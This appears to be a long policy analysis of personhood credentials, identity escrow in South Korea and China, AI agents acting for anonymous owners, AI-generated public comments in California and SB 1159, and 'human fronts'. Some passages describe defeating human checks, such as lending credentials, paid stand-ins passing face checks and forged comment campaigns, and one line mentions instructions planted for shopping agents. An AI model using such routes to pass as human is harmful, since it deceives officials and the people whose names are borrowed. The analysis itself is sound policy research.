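Unlike personhood credentials, most government digital identity systems identify the user. Estonia's national card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online and identifies whoever signs. Selective disclosure, which agents' tokens can also use, would let Anna prove that she is over 18, or that she holds a valid identity card, without giving her name.

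But it does not tell a website whether two accounts belong to one person. Showing the issuer's signature on her card would expose a second account, but would also link her visits to different sites. If she hides the signature, she can open as many accounts as she likes. A pseudonym like H(s, v) avoids both problems. The EU's wallet regulation provides for pseudonyms, but a pseudonym that people can replace at will does not limit anyone to one account.

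A democratic government has an advantage over World because voters can remove the people who run it. But governments also have powers that no company has. A government can order a website to hand over its records, so the cryptography must still protect Anna when the state holds both the issuer's and the website's records. It can also refuse credentials to people it dislikes.

### People without papers, and people who say no

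About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping one. World's approach has the advantage that almost everyone has an iris, but not everyone lives near an Orb or is willing to look into one. Biometric systems can also be less accurate for some groups.

Adler and colleagues reply that there should be several issuers using different methods. A refugee without a passport could use an iris scan, and somebody who objects to biometrics could use a tax number. But a person who qualifies with three issuers could then open three verified accounts on a site that accepts all three. Three is far fewer than 34, and the tradeoff seems worthwhile on a discussion forum, though it would be harder to accept in a vote.

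Having several issuers would also limit the power of each. An issuer can decide which websites may use its credentials. India's government, for example, requires private companies to apply before they can identify people through Aadhaar, its biometric identity scheme. Some issuers also have a financial interest. World, for instance, has its own cryptocurrency and has paid people in it for enrolling. In Spain it planned to try rewards such as digital subscriptions instead. Payment in any form makes it harder to judge how freely a poor person has consented to a scan.

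Personhood credentials also give websites more power over their users. At present, someone whom a platform bans by mistake can open another account, but if the platform requires a personhood credential, the ban could be permanent. Adler and colleagues ask only that users be able to find and understand the rules beforehand. This does not help someone banned by mistake, who would need a right to appeal.

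### From optional to expected

Adler and colleagues say that credentials are less likely to exclude people if websites require them only for extra features. Yet a credential can become hard to refuse without anyone requiring it. Suppose a forum has 10,000 human members and 10,000 bots. If 8,000 of the humans get verified, the unverified accounts are the 10,000 bots and the remaining 2,000 humans, so the share of bots among unverified accounts rises from 50 to 83 percent. A sensible reader would start to ignore unverified accounts, including those of the 2,000 humans, who have done nothing differently.

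Economists call this unraveling. Adler and colleagues welcome it for AI agents, because operators of honest agents would have a reason to verify them and the rest would look suspicious. They worry that readers might dismiss unverified people in the same way, but they also urge governments to promote credentials and use them in public consultations, which would speed up the unraveling. The law can set limits, as when India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require Aadhaar details to open an account. A similar rule could protect unverified people's access to essential services, but it would not make readers take an unverified stranger seriously.

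This kind of pressure matters most to people with reason to fear exposure. Adler and colleagues quote *McIntyre* on the honourable tradition of anonymous dissent and recognise that people must also believe they are anonymous before they will speak. A whistleblower cannot check a zero-knowledge proof herself, so she has to decide whether to trust an organisation that has just examined her passport or scanned her eye, and she may well decide to say nothing.

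In the Stratton case, a personhood credential would have kept canvassers' names out of the mayor's file, but it would not have answered Stevens's other objections, about having to ask permission and being unable to speak on impulse. Those objections would apply in full if an American state required a credential for posting about politics, however good the cryptography was, but not if a private forum chose to require one.

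### One person, many agents

A person can also use a personhood credential to back an AI agent. In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a person with a World ID delegate it to an agent. World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, and says the agent can prove that a unique person stands behind it without revealing who. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. World has since expanded access to AgentKit, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, remarked that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

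Anna could let an agent use her pseudonym at a particular shop. If she sent a hundred agents, all would present the same H(s, v), and the shop would count one customer. This would also expose a trick that Adler and colleagues describe, in which a buyer has several agents make low offers to make the seller think the goods are worth little.

It also makes Anna accountable for what her agents do. If they book ten appointments at a clinic and cancel them all, the clinic can refuse her pseudonym, and every agent that uses it, without knowing her name. Nobody else needs to know who she is either, whereas the booking company that called her "client 4471" did know. If the European Commission's rule that agents must disclose whom they act for allows a pseudonym, this might be the most private way to comply.

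Websites could also cap how much each person's agents do in a day, or forbid delegation altogether, as a dating site might. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a user can verify an account herself and then hand it to an agent, or sell or lend her credential to a stranger. The permission given to an agent can also expire or include a spending cap, as with delegation tokens. Much of this technology is unfinished. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use blockchains, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had been finalized.

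Engineers are working on similar proofs for other systems. Records of an agent's actions now lead back only to a key or an account, according to Zagarella's internet draft, *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*. The draft proposes adding a compact statement that a verified, living person is at the head of the chain, without naming that person. Small additions can undo the privacy of such schemes. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* notes that a user's authorisation can include unique identifiers. If Anna's agent showed the same identifier to the clinic and the rent site, they could link her visits even if she used a different pseudonym at each.

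A human-backed agent must still disclose that it is an agent. If a forum gave Anna and her software the same "verified human" badge, readers would be worse off than with no badge, because they would trust the software more. The proof therefore has to show the forum whether it comes from Anna or from software she has authorised.

Nobody can learn from the credential alone whom to sue. If Anna's agent ran up a large unpaid bill, the clinic could ban her pseudonym but could not find her. A court could not find her either if the issuer had kept no link between her name and her secret. Adler and colleagues accept that a website's operator will sometimes need to know exactly whom an agent represents.

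## Letting an agent's owner stay anonymous: identity escrow in South Korea and China

Identity escrow makes it possible to find the person whose agent left a bill unpaid. A record links her credential to her name. The public and businesses can't see the record, but somebody can use it to recover her name under set conditions, such as a court order. How much this protects people depends on who holds the record and what conditions allow it to be opened. South Korea had a crude form of escrow on its largest websites from 2007 to 2012, and state bodies in China have built a more elaborate one for AI agents.

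### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's law let people post under screen names, but large websites had to verify their identities first. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), the legislature adopted the rule in January 2007 after anonymous posters exposed or viciously abused people in several incidents around 2005.

The law first covered portals and sites for user-created content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Most had credit-rating agencies check details such as a user's name and resident registration number (the national identification number). Sites had to keep the verification data until six months after a post came down.

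The regulator exempted blogs and social networks because it considered them private. Google refused to comply and switched off uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site, but users got around this by changing their country setting, as Caragliano recounts in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*.

The evidence that the law reduced abuse is mixed. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), compared two discussion forums. On the forum where people used pseudonyms, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after it. The share had risen over the same period a year earlier, so the season does not explain the fall. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.71 percent.

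This suggests that the law had some effect where people had been anonymous, though the study covers only one forum of each kind. Cho and Kim followed individuals who had used swear words before the law took effect, and found that the most frequent posters among them became more likely to swear again. Part of the overall fall may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. Poynter (2012) reported that the regulator's own study found a fall of only 0.9 percent in malicious comments. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* (2013) found fewer comments on the portal Daum after the law and suggested a chilling effect. Cho and Kim saw no lasting drop in participation on the forums they studied.

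Hackers also targeted the stored identities. In July 2011 they stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by SK Communications, in a country of 49 million people. The details included names, mobile numbers and email addresses, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea*. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* blamed the law for making the breach worse, which is only partly fair. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified people at sign-up before 2007. But the law gave those sites a reason to continue. Within weeks of the breach, the government said it would scrap the system.

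The Constitutional Court acted first, unanimously striking down the rule on 23 August 2012. The online newspaper Media Today had brought the case with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but thought the state could achieve it with less restrictive measures. The police could usually trace an offender through an internet address. Offenders could avoid this by using someone else's computer, but they could also get past the real-name check by using someone else's name and number. Sites could remove unlawful posts, and victims could sue.

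The Court also objected that the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". A site might hold an author's identity indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all, and anyone who disliked the check could move to a foreign site. The judges noted that the regulator's own research did not show a significant fall in defamatory posts.

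In 2022, however, the Court upheld a similar rule for public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. Escrow also persisted on ordinary sites. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) reported that most sites could no longer collect identification numbers, but that mobile phone companies still required them. The police may therefore still be able to identify a user when a site has only their phone number.

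### China's network identity and its plans for agents

China adopted real-name registration for microblogs just as South Korea was abandoning its rule. Beijing's city government required it from March 2012, and national legislation followed late that year. Users could keep their screen names but had to register their real details with the platform. Caragliano reports that about 19 million of Sina Weibo's 300 million users had registered by Beijing's deadline.

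In 2025 the Ministry of Public Security and five other departments changed who needs to hold those details. Their *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025, set rules for a national service that checks identities for platforms. Anyone with a valid identity document can apply for a "network number", a string of letters and digits with no readable personal information. When a platform has to verify a user who chooses this method, the service normally reports only whether the check succeeded. The platform may not demand the user's name unless another law requires it or the user agrees.

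Using the service is voluntary, and platforms must treat people who verify their identity in other ways the same as those who use it. About 6 million people had activated an ID by May 2025, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025).

A platform that never receives its users' names cannot leak them in a breach, even one affecting 35 million people. But users must still register, and the ministry, which also oversees the police, can identify the person behind each number. The Measures allow the service to use the data only to register and verify identities, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

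China's official plans for agents are much less settled. In May 2026 three government bodies issued policy guidelines proposing to "explore" registration platforms where agents would have digital identities, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The three bodies also want agents' behaviour to be traceable in key applications.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) explains that, under national standards published in 2026, a registration provider would verify an agent, assign it a unique code and issue credentials that the provider could later suspend or revoke. Agents would authenticate each other before interacting. The standards are guidance documents, as Ma (2026) reports, so they do not in themselves require anyone to register an agent.

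### Splitting the link between agent and owner

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a Chinese agent might be traceable while its owner stays unnamed. It describes a system built by He, Shan and colleagues, who call their method split-knowledge binding. One state body knows who a person is, another knows which agents belong to that person, and neither has both facts.

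Suppose Li Min owns a small shop and wants an AI agent to order stock. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks her documents and face. The ministry gives SIC a reference for her, say R58, and confirms that she is a real person, but does not pass on her name. It would give any other organisation a different reference for her.

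She does this once. To add an agent, she installs SIC's connecting software on her computer and registers the agent's public key. SIC records that the key belongs to R58 and issues a credential as proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. For a company's agent, a state register of organisations replaces the ministry's check.

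The ministry can now match R58 to Li Min's name but has no record of her agent. SIC can match the agent's address to R58 but does not know her name. If a wholesaler requires proof that a verified person is behind the agent, it receives a new proof with each of the agent's requests and keeps it. The proof contains neither Li Min's name nor R58.

The wholesaler also sees the agent's address, which is the same everywhere. Two wholesalers could therefore compare records and list everything the agent had bought from either of them. Personhood credentials avoid this by using a different pseudonym at each site.

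According to He and colleagues, all of this already works in internal tests. Outsiders cannot verify this because the system is closed. He founded a company that helped develop it and owns part of the joint venture that runs it, and the other authors work for institutions involved. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place on time. Several safeguards are only recommendations, including an independent oversight body, time limits on tracing powers and published statistics on traces.

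### Requests, collusion and leaks

If Li Min's agent orders goods and never pays, the wholesaler cannot find out who she is on its own and has to persuade the authorities to trace her. They require SIC to hand over the reference for the agent's address, R58, and then require the ministry to identify the person it belongs to. Only the investigating authority ends up with both facts, and the system does not notify Li Min. The trace leads to whoever passed the face check, who may be a stand-in paid to do so. Since one check is enough for any number of agents, a large fraud could rely on a single stand-in. If an agent caused harm without presenting a proof or signing anything, the authorities could not trace its owner this way.

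SIC and the ministry are supposed to answer only valid legal demands, but no technical barrier stops them from answering an unlawful one. The safeguard is that officials in both places would have to cooperate, and each place may keep a log. But each log contains only half the trace, and He and colleagues concede that no oversight body can currently combine the two. An auditor could see that SIC released R58 but not whose name it led to.

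The split is even weaker if the police are investigating, because the ministry that oversees them runs the service that holds the names, so they would have to ask only one outside body.

If the two holders collude, the design fails completely, because they can match R58 in both databases with one search. A cryptographic scheme could prevent this. If five institutions each held part of a key and a trace required any three of them, two colluding institutions would learn nothing. He and colleagues accept that such a scheme would resist abuse better, but object that the state would appoint the key holders anyway, that absent holders could block a legitimate trace, and that the ministry's national service would need rebuilding. The first objection is a good one in China, but it is weaker where some of the holders could be courts or universities that the government does not control.

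The design protects owners best when only one database leaks. A thief who copied the ministry's records would get owners' names, which is harmful in itself, but not their agents. SIC's records would reveal agents without names, but they would also show which agents share an owner, since all of Li Min's are filed under R58. If one of her agents regularly orders deliveries to her shop, anyone who recognises that agent as hers can identify the rest.

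### When the state is the party feared

Suppose Li Min registers a second agent, which collects and posts her neighbours' complaints about a chemical plant. Caragliano describes street protests against such plants in several Chinese cities in 2011 and 2012, when residents filled microblogs with pictures that the mainstream press hardly covered. A local official who wants to know who runs the agent could seek a full trace, but he might not need one. If SIC told him which other agents belong to R58, he could ask the wholesaler where it delivers the first agent's orders, and he would then have Li Min's name without involving the ministry.

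The state can also stop her agents without learning who she is. SIC can block everything filed under R58 at the request of authorised government agencies, and her agents would then fail their next check. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch". They say officials have not yet decided which agencies may use it or whether its targets can appeal. South Korea's law had no direct equivalent. Someone who wants to publish may be little better off being blocked anonymously than being named.

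He and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could call the design "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is voluntary and that businesses really are excluded. In their view, whether to use escrow depends on whether a person has more to fear from companies or from the state, and on whether courts credibly restrain the tracing authority. Where courts do not, they advise against using it. They decline to apply this test to China, calling it a legal question beyond their expertise.

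That is an important question to leave open in a paper about a Chinese system. The design protects Li Min from wholesalers but gives her hardly any protection from a government that wants to find her. She can leave her second agent unregistered, but sites that demand proof will turn it away. A future law could also make registration compulsory.

Outside the agent's home country, the arrangement depends on trust between governments. A German clinic could learn that a verified person stands behind a Chinese agent. That might satisfy the European Commission's rule on disclosing whom an agent acts for, if the rule allows a pseudonym. But to pursue an unpaid bill, the clinic would need the Chinese authorities to trace that person. According to a prediction by He and colleagues, countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and agents will split into the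 same two groups.

### Agents that hide the shopper

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats the agent as a risk that escrow makes tolerable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, see agents as a way to regain the anonymity that people had when they paid cash. Their example is a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised subject. Her agent buys it through its own account, pays with a single-use card or cryptocurrency, and has it sent to a parcel locker, so the shop learns nothing about her.

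A shop that knows nothing about its customers cannot treat them differently by race or age. Mukherjee and Chang argue that much modern discrimination works through proxies, neutral facts such as a postcode that stand in for a protected trait. They cite a newspaper investigation which found that Staples varied its online prices according to where it thought customers were. Removing a customer's race from the data does not prevent discrimination by proxy, because software can infer race from the remaining data, which an anonymous agent also withholds.

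Anonymity also removes evidence of discrimination. Someone who sues for discrimination in the United States usually has to show that the seller treated a comparable customer of another group better, or that a policy harmed one group more. If every customer is an anonymous agent, the seller's records don't show which group each customer belongs to. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a plaintiff must also state facts that make her claim plausible before she can demand those records, so her case could fail at the outset. Programmes that favour disadvantaged groups would also struggle to recognise the people they are meant to help.

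Mukherjee and Chang overstate the loss of proof. Investigators can test a shop by sending it agents that disclose different information. If 500 agents give a postcode in a mainly Black district, 500 give one in a mainly white district, and the shop quotes the first group higher prices, the investigators have evidence no single customer could have collected. ProPublica's simulated shopper worked similarly. The Stealth Bot bill, however, would outlaw some such tests by AI agents.

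A more serious objection is that few purchases are as anonymous as the book. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that a delivery address, payment data or a recognisable device could undo the protection. Even a parcel locker reveals roughly where its user lives. Their argument is also weakest where discrimination does the most damage. A lender has to know who is borrowing, and a landlord has to know who is moving in, so an agent could at best hide the applicant's identity during the first enquiries.

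Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to adopt such agents first, which would concentrate discrimination on those who remain visible. They suggest that governments provide or subsidise agents, as public libraries offer free internet access, or require large platforms to offer agents for free.

### Fraud, and shops that refuse agents

An agent that hides an embarrassed reader's identity can also hide a thief's. Mukherjee and Chang reject a rule that agents must identify their users to shops, because it would remove the anonymity that agents are meant to provide. They propose that agents' providers keep records that only a judge could order them to release, and that insurance or a compensation fund repay victims.

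The first proposal is identity escrow with a private company as the sole holder. It has the weakness that the breach at SK Communications exposed. The records would also be more sensitive, because they would link names to purchases that people had paid to conceal. A provider could reduce the danger by leaving the names with a separate organisation, as the Chinese system does. Insurance would not require records, but honest customers would presumably pay for it, and it would do little to deter the thief.

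Shops may refuse agents, since a customer without a profile is worth less to them. Mukherjee and Chang accept that American law presumably allows this, but argue that it sometimes should not, because banning agents restores a shop's ability to discriminate. They compare such bans to the laws that once required free Black Americans to carry papers. That comparison goes too far, because those laws singled people out by race and exposed anyone without papers to jail or sale, while a customer whose agent is turned away can usually place the order herself. Public-accommodations law forbids refusing customers on grounds such as race, but not for using an agent. Shops also have reasons for caution unrelated to profiling, including the planted instructions that Amazon complained of in its dispute with Perplexity.

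A shop worried mainly about fraud might accept an agent that proved a traceable person was behind it. The Chinese system offers this proof, but it would not give the reader the anonymity that Mukherjee and Chang describe, because her agent's unchanging address would let shops build a history of its purchases. If she registered a new agent for each purchase, each would look like a different customer to the shops, but SIC would have a record showing that they all belonged to her.

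## AI-written public comments under residents' names, and California's 2026 response

Escrow and personhood credentials aim to show that there is a real person behind an agent. In 2025, air regulators in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails under residents' names, but some of those residents later said they had not written them. California responded in September 2026 with SB 1159, a law on using AI to comment on public business and request records. Its opponents warned that officials could hardly apply it without questioning people who are legally allowed to comment under an alias.

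### The campaign against the gas-heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff had spent nearly two years on two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, with fees of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025). The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its board rejected them seven to five on 6 June 2025.

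In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced more than 20,000 of the opposing comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The report, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, identified the client as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

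In a written statement, Klink said district staff had explained the cost of the rules badly, and that CiviClick had informed residents and made it easy for them to write to the board. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), QOSHE's repost of a Fast Company article.

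Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that Clevinger denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers it to clients for personalising messages. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district examined the emails' language and metadata but reached no definite finding, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

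### Five replies from 172 people

Some of the emails were odd enough to worry the district's staff. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the supposed senders and asked whether they had sent or authorised a comment. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, who also said they hadn't sent anything.

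These denials are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how many of the emails were false. Even if the five people who replied to the district were a random sample of senders, three denials out of five would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the emails being false. They probably weren't, since someone alarmed to find her name on a letter she didn't send has more reason to reply than someone who sent it. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

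The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored article advertising CiviClick, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Board members who voted no cited the cost to households, as in Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). The federal prosecutor for Los Angeles had also threatened to sue if the rules passed. Two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way to change the result.

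Takemura reported that prosecutors had not opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026. That month, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to open one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

Groups that supported the rules have also built a searchable database from the district's records so that residents can check whether somebody used their names (Public Comment Search, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*). In *Doe v. Reed*, Chief Justice Roberts saw the same benefit in publishing petition signatures. But anyone can also look up a neighbour and learn that she opposed the rules, or that somebody made it look as if she did.

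### The Bay Area emails

The evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where another air district was considering its own pollution rules. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to email the district's board members privately. A watchdog group, the Energy and Policy Institute, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

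The San Francisco Chronicle's *'This was forged'* takes its title from the reaction of Anthony Clewis, a San Pablo resident who said he never wrote the letter sent in his name. The newspaper confirmed that at least 10 of the emails, nearly one in eight, were sent without the named person's consent. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but this doesn't establish that AI wrote these emails.

### What the named person agreed to

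Suppose a campaign contacts Rosa, a Riverside resident, about the gas-heater rules. An AI drafts an email from her answers to some questions, and she reads it and sends it. This is consented drafting, and the opinion is hers, as it would be if a neighbour had helped with the wording. CiviClick describes its AI tools in much this way. For example, a supporter might answer a question about how a tax increase would affect their budget, and the platform would then tailor an email to the answer.

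Alternatively, Rosa taps a button to say she opposes the rules, and the platform sends the board an email that she has consented to but never sees. The board can fairly count her as an opponent, but if the email says she can't afford to rewire her kitchen, she hasn't confirmed that claim. If the campaign takes her name from a list and never asks her, it has forged her consent.

The three people who told the South Coast district that they knew nothing about the emails may have been victims of forgery, or they may have tapped a button and never seen the resulting email. To find out which, an investigator would need CiviClick's records of what each person saw and approved.

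An AI label would not distinguish these cases, because if an AI wrote all three of Rosa's emails, all three would carry the same label. The label might lead the board to discount the email she read and approved, and it would not correct the false claim in the forged one. A forger who typed the email himself would not need a label. Forgery on a huge scale is also possible without modern chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake, according to QOSHE.

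Operator and principal disclosure would have been more useful to the board. If every email had named CiviClick, Klink and whoever paid them, the members would have known that the emails came from one organised campaign, though not whether Rosa had agreed to anything. Residents who wanted to stay anonymous would not have been exposed, because the duty to disclose would fall on the company and its client. That duty resembles the reporting of campaign spending that the Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley*.

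### SB 1159

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its report. Nobody voted against it in committee or on the floor, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September as Chapter 863 of the 2026 statutes. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public comment depends on people having to make some effort to express an opinion. If AI reduces that effort to zero, he argued, a mayor or senator can't tell what matters to the public. Form letters already make this harder to judge, but they are easy to recognise because they repeat the same wording, which AI can vary.

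The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven California laws. The Public Records Act and the Legislative Open Records Act cover access to records, the Bagley-Keene Act covers meetings of state bodies, and the Brown Act covers meetings of local bodies. The other three are the Administrative Procedure Act, the Environmental Quality Act and the Coastal Act. Companies and associations still count as persons wherever these laws already included them.

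This part of the law may change very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) observes that no government agency currently treats AI systems as people, so the bill's effect is "not entirely clear". The South Coast emails were presented as coming from residents, and a definition that excludes machines does not help an agency discover when that is false. SB 1001 would not have helped either, because it covers only sales and elections.

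SB 1159 also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. The tool comes from California's AI Transparency Act, which requires companies whose generative AI systems have over a million monthly users to offer one free. According to the Assembly committee, each company's tool detects whether that company's own system made or altered audio, images or video. The committee's description does not include text, so the tool apparently would not help agencies identify mass emails written by AI. It might help a city clerk who suspects that a recorded speaker is synthetic, but only if the clerk uses the tool from the company whose system made or altered the recording.

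The new section 8319 is more relevant to the two campaigns. It forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This covers both forged consent and comments attributed to residents who don't exist. It probably doesn't cover comments that a resident never saw, such as Rosa's, because she did authorise the campaign to write for her.

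A prosecutor would have to prove that the sender used AI and knew that the person had not taken part. If Clevinger's denial is true, section 8319 would not cover the South Coast emails even if every one were forged, because a program that pastes names into a template does not meet the law's definition of AI. The ban would have been more useful without the words "artificial intelligence", since a forged comment does the same harm whether a person or AI writes it. The section also sets no penalty and names no enforcer, so prosecutors may have to rely on other laws, such as those against identity theft.

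### The objection from people who use aliases

Two Californian groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people commenting under the Brown Act need not give their names or addresses and may use an alias. It argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could not decide accurately without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition likewise warned that officials would have to "interrogate records requesters and members of the public".

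Both groups feared that agencies would misuse the power. An agency could avoid an awkward records request, or leave a comment out of the record, by declaring that it came from an AI. Oakland Privacy predicted that "you're not human, you're an AI" could become a new official response to unwelcome speech, according to *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, which Cabaldon chairs. The groups also considered the bill unnecessary because agencies can already ask requesters to narrow overly broad or burdensome requests.

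Cabaldon accepted three amendments in June. The most important protects people who use AI in their own dealings with an agency, including through assistive technology, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Another added the ban that became section 8319. The third replaced "artificial intelligence detection tool" with "disclosure verification tool", to match a separate bill amending the AI Transparency Act.

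The first of the amendments answers part of the objection, because an agency can no longer treat signs of AI drafting as proof that no person was involved. But the law still has no procedure for deciding whether a commenter is human. It does not set a standard of proof, require the agency to notify a person whose comment it rejects, or give that person an appeal. It also does not mention aliases. The limit on volume may give officials a new reason to identify commenters, because they can't tell whether forty comments under forty names exceed one person's ordinary participation unless they know who sent them.

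### A disabled resident, a reporter and an alias

A man who can't type and has difficulty speaking might give an AI a few points about the air rules, approve the comment it writes and have it email the board. The law clearly protects him. If he uses a synthetic voice at an online meeting, a verification tool may correctly detect that AI produced the sound, but he is still the one taking part. He is less clearly protected if he comments on every item on every agenda, because the clerk may find that excessive. Oakland Privacy notes that some people have always done this in person, and a disabled resident should be able to as well.

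A reporter faces more risk. If she uses an AI agent to ask 400 local agencies for their contracts with a surveillance company, each agency receives one request. The law refers to a person's engagement with "a governmental agency", so the better reading is that she stays within the limit. If she sends 40 follow-up requests to one city in a week, the city could cite the Senate committee's remark that a motivated person might file dozens of requests in a year to argue that she exceeded it.

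Exceeding the limit would not in itself break the law. But the city might refuse to answer, arguing that the requests came from her agent and not from a "person". She could reply that she is the requester and the agent only sent the emails. She would probably be right, but a long argument could delay her story. Her newspaper gets less explicit protection than she does, because the clause on using AI mentions only natural persons.

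Suppose a woman who works for a gas company supports the rules. She comments as "Pat Rivera" so that her employer won't find out, and has an AI rewrite her draft to disguise her style. This probably doesn't violate section 8319, because a natural person submitted the comment, even though the name is invented. She would violate it if she sent the same view under ten aliases to look like ten people.

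She would have difficulty proving it. An official who looked for Pat Rivera in public records would find nobody, just as he would for a resident invented by a campaign. If he demanded identification, she would have to reveal her real name or lose her comment. Answering an email like the ones the South Coast district sent would be safer, because she would only need access to the account she used to confirm that she wrote the comment.

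### Checking a comment without a name

The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. A planning consultant suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code, which would deter fewer people than a stricter check. But a campaign that has bought a list of residents will often have their ZIP codes too.

An agency could instead email each commenter the full text of the comment and count it only after the recipient confirms it. This would show Rosa what a campaign had written for her and alert her to a forgery, if the message reached her own address. Pat could confirm from an account that doesn't contain her name. A forger could still open thousands of email accounts. A personhood credential would make that harder, but requiring one would exclude some real residents.

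Federal agencies don't have to verify commenters' identities, according to O'Reilly. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require human verification of comments submitted electronically. Some agencies are instead considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg article quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Even a perfect filter of this kind would reject the email that Rosa read and approved, but accept a forged one typed by hand.

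## People who lend their identity to machines

A human front is a real person whose name, account, face or credential makes a machine's activity look human. For example, a campaign that sends an AI's email under Rosa's name uses her as a front. Identity laundering means using a front to get past a disclosure rule or a check for humans. The check may work as designed and correctly detect a real person, even though a machine does what follows.

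### What people lend, and whether they know

Some fronts lend only a name, like the residents whose names appeared under comments to California's air districts. Others rent out or sell a verified account, or a personhood credential, which can open verified accounts on many sites. A front can also show their face in a video interview or identity check, or go somewhere in person, for example to collect a parcel. An operator can use a name or an account for months after one handover, but needs the front again whenever somebody asks to see a face.

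Some fronts know what their account is being used for. Others know only that they have lent it, and victims of identity theft don't know that their identity is being used. People dealing with the machine can't tell these cases apart, but the law has to distinguish them because the threat of punishment deters only people who know they are taking part.

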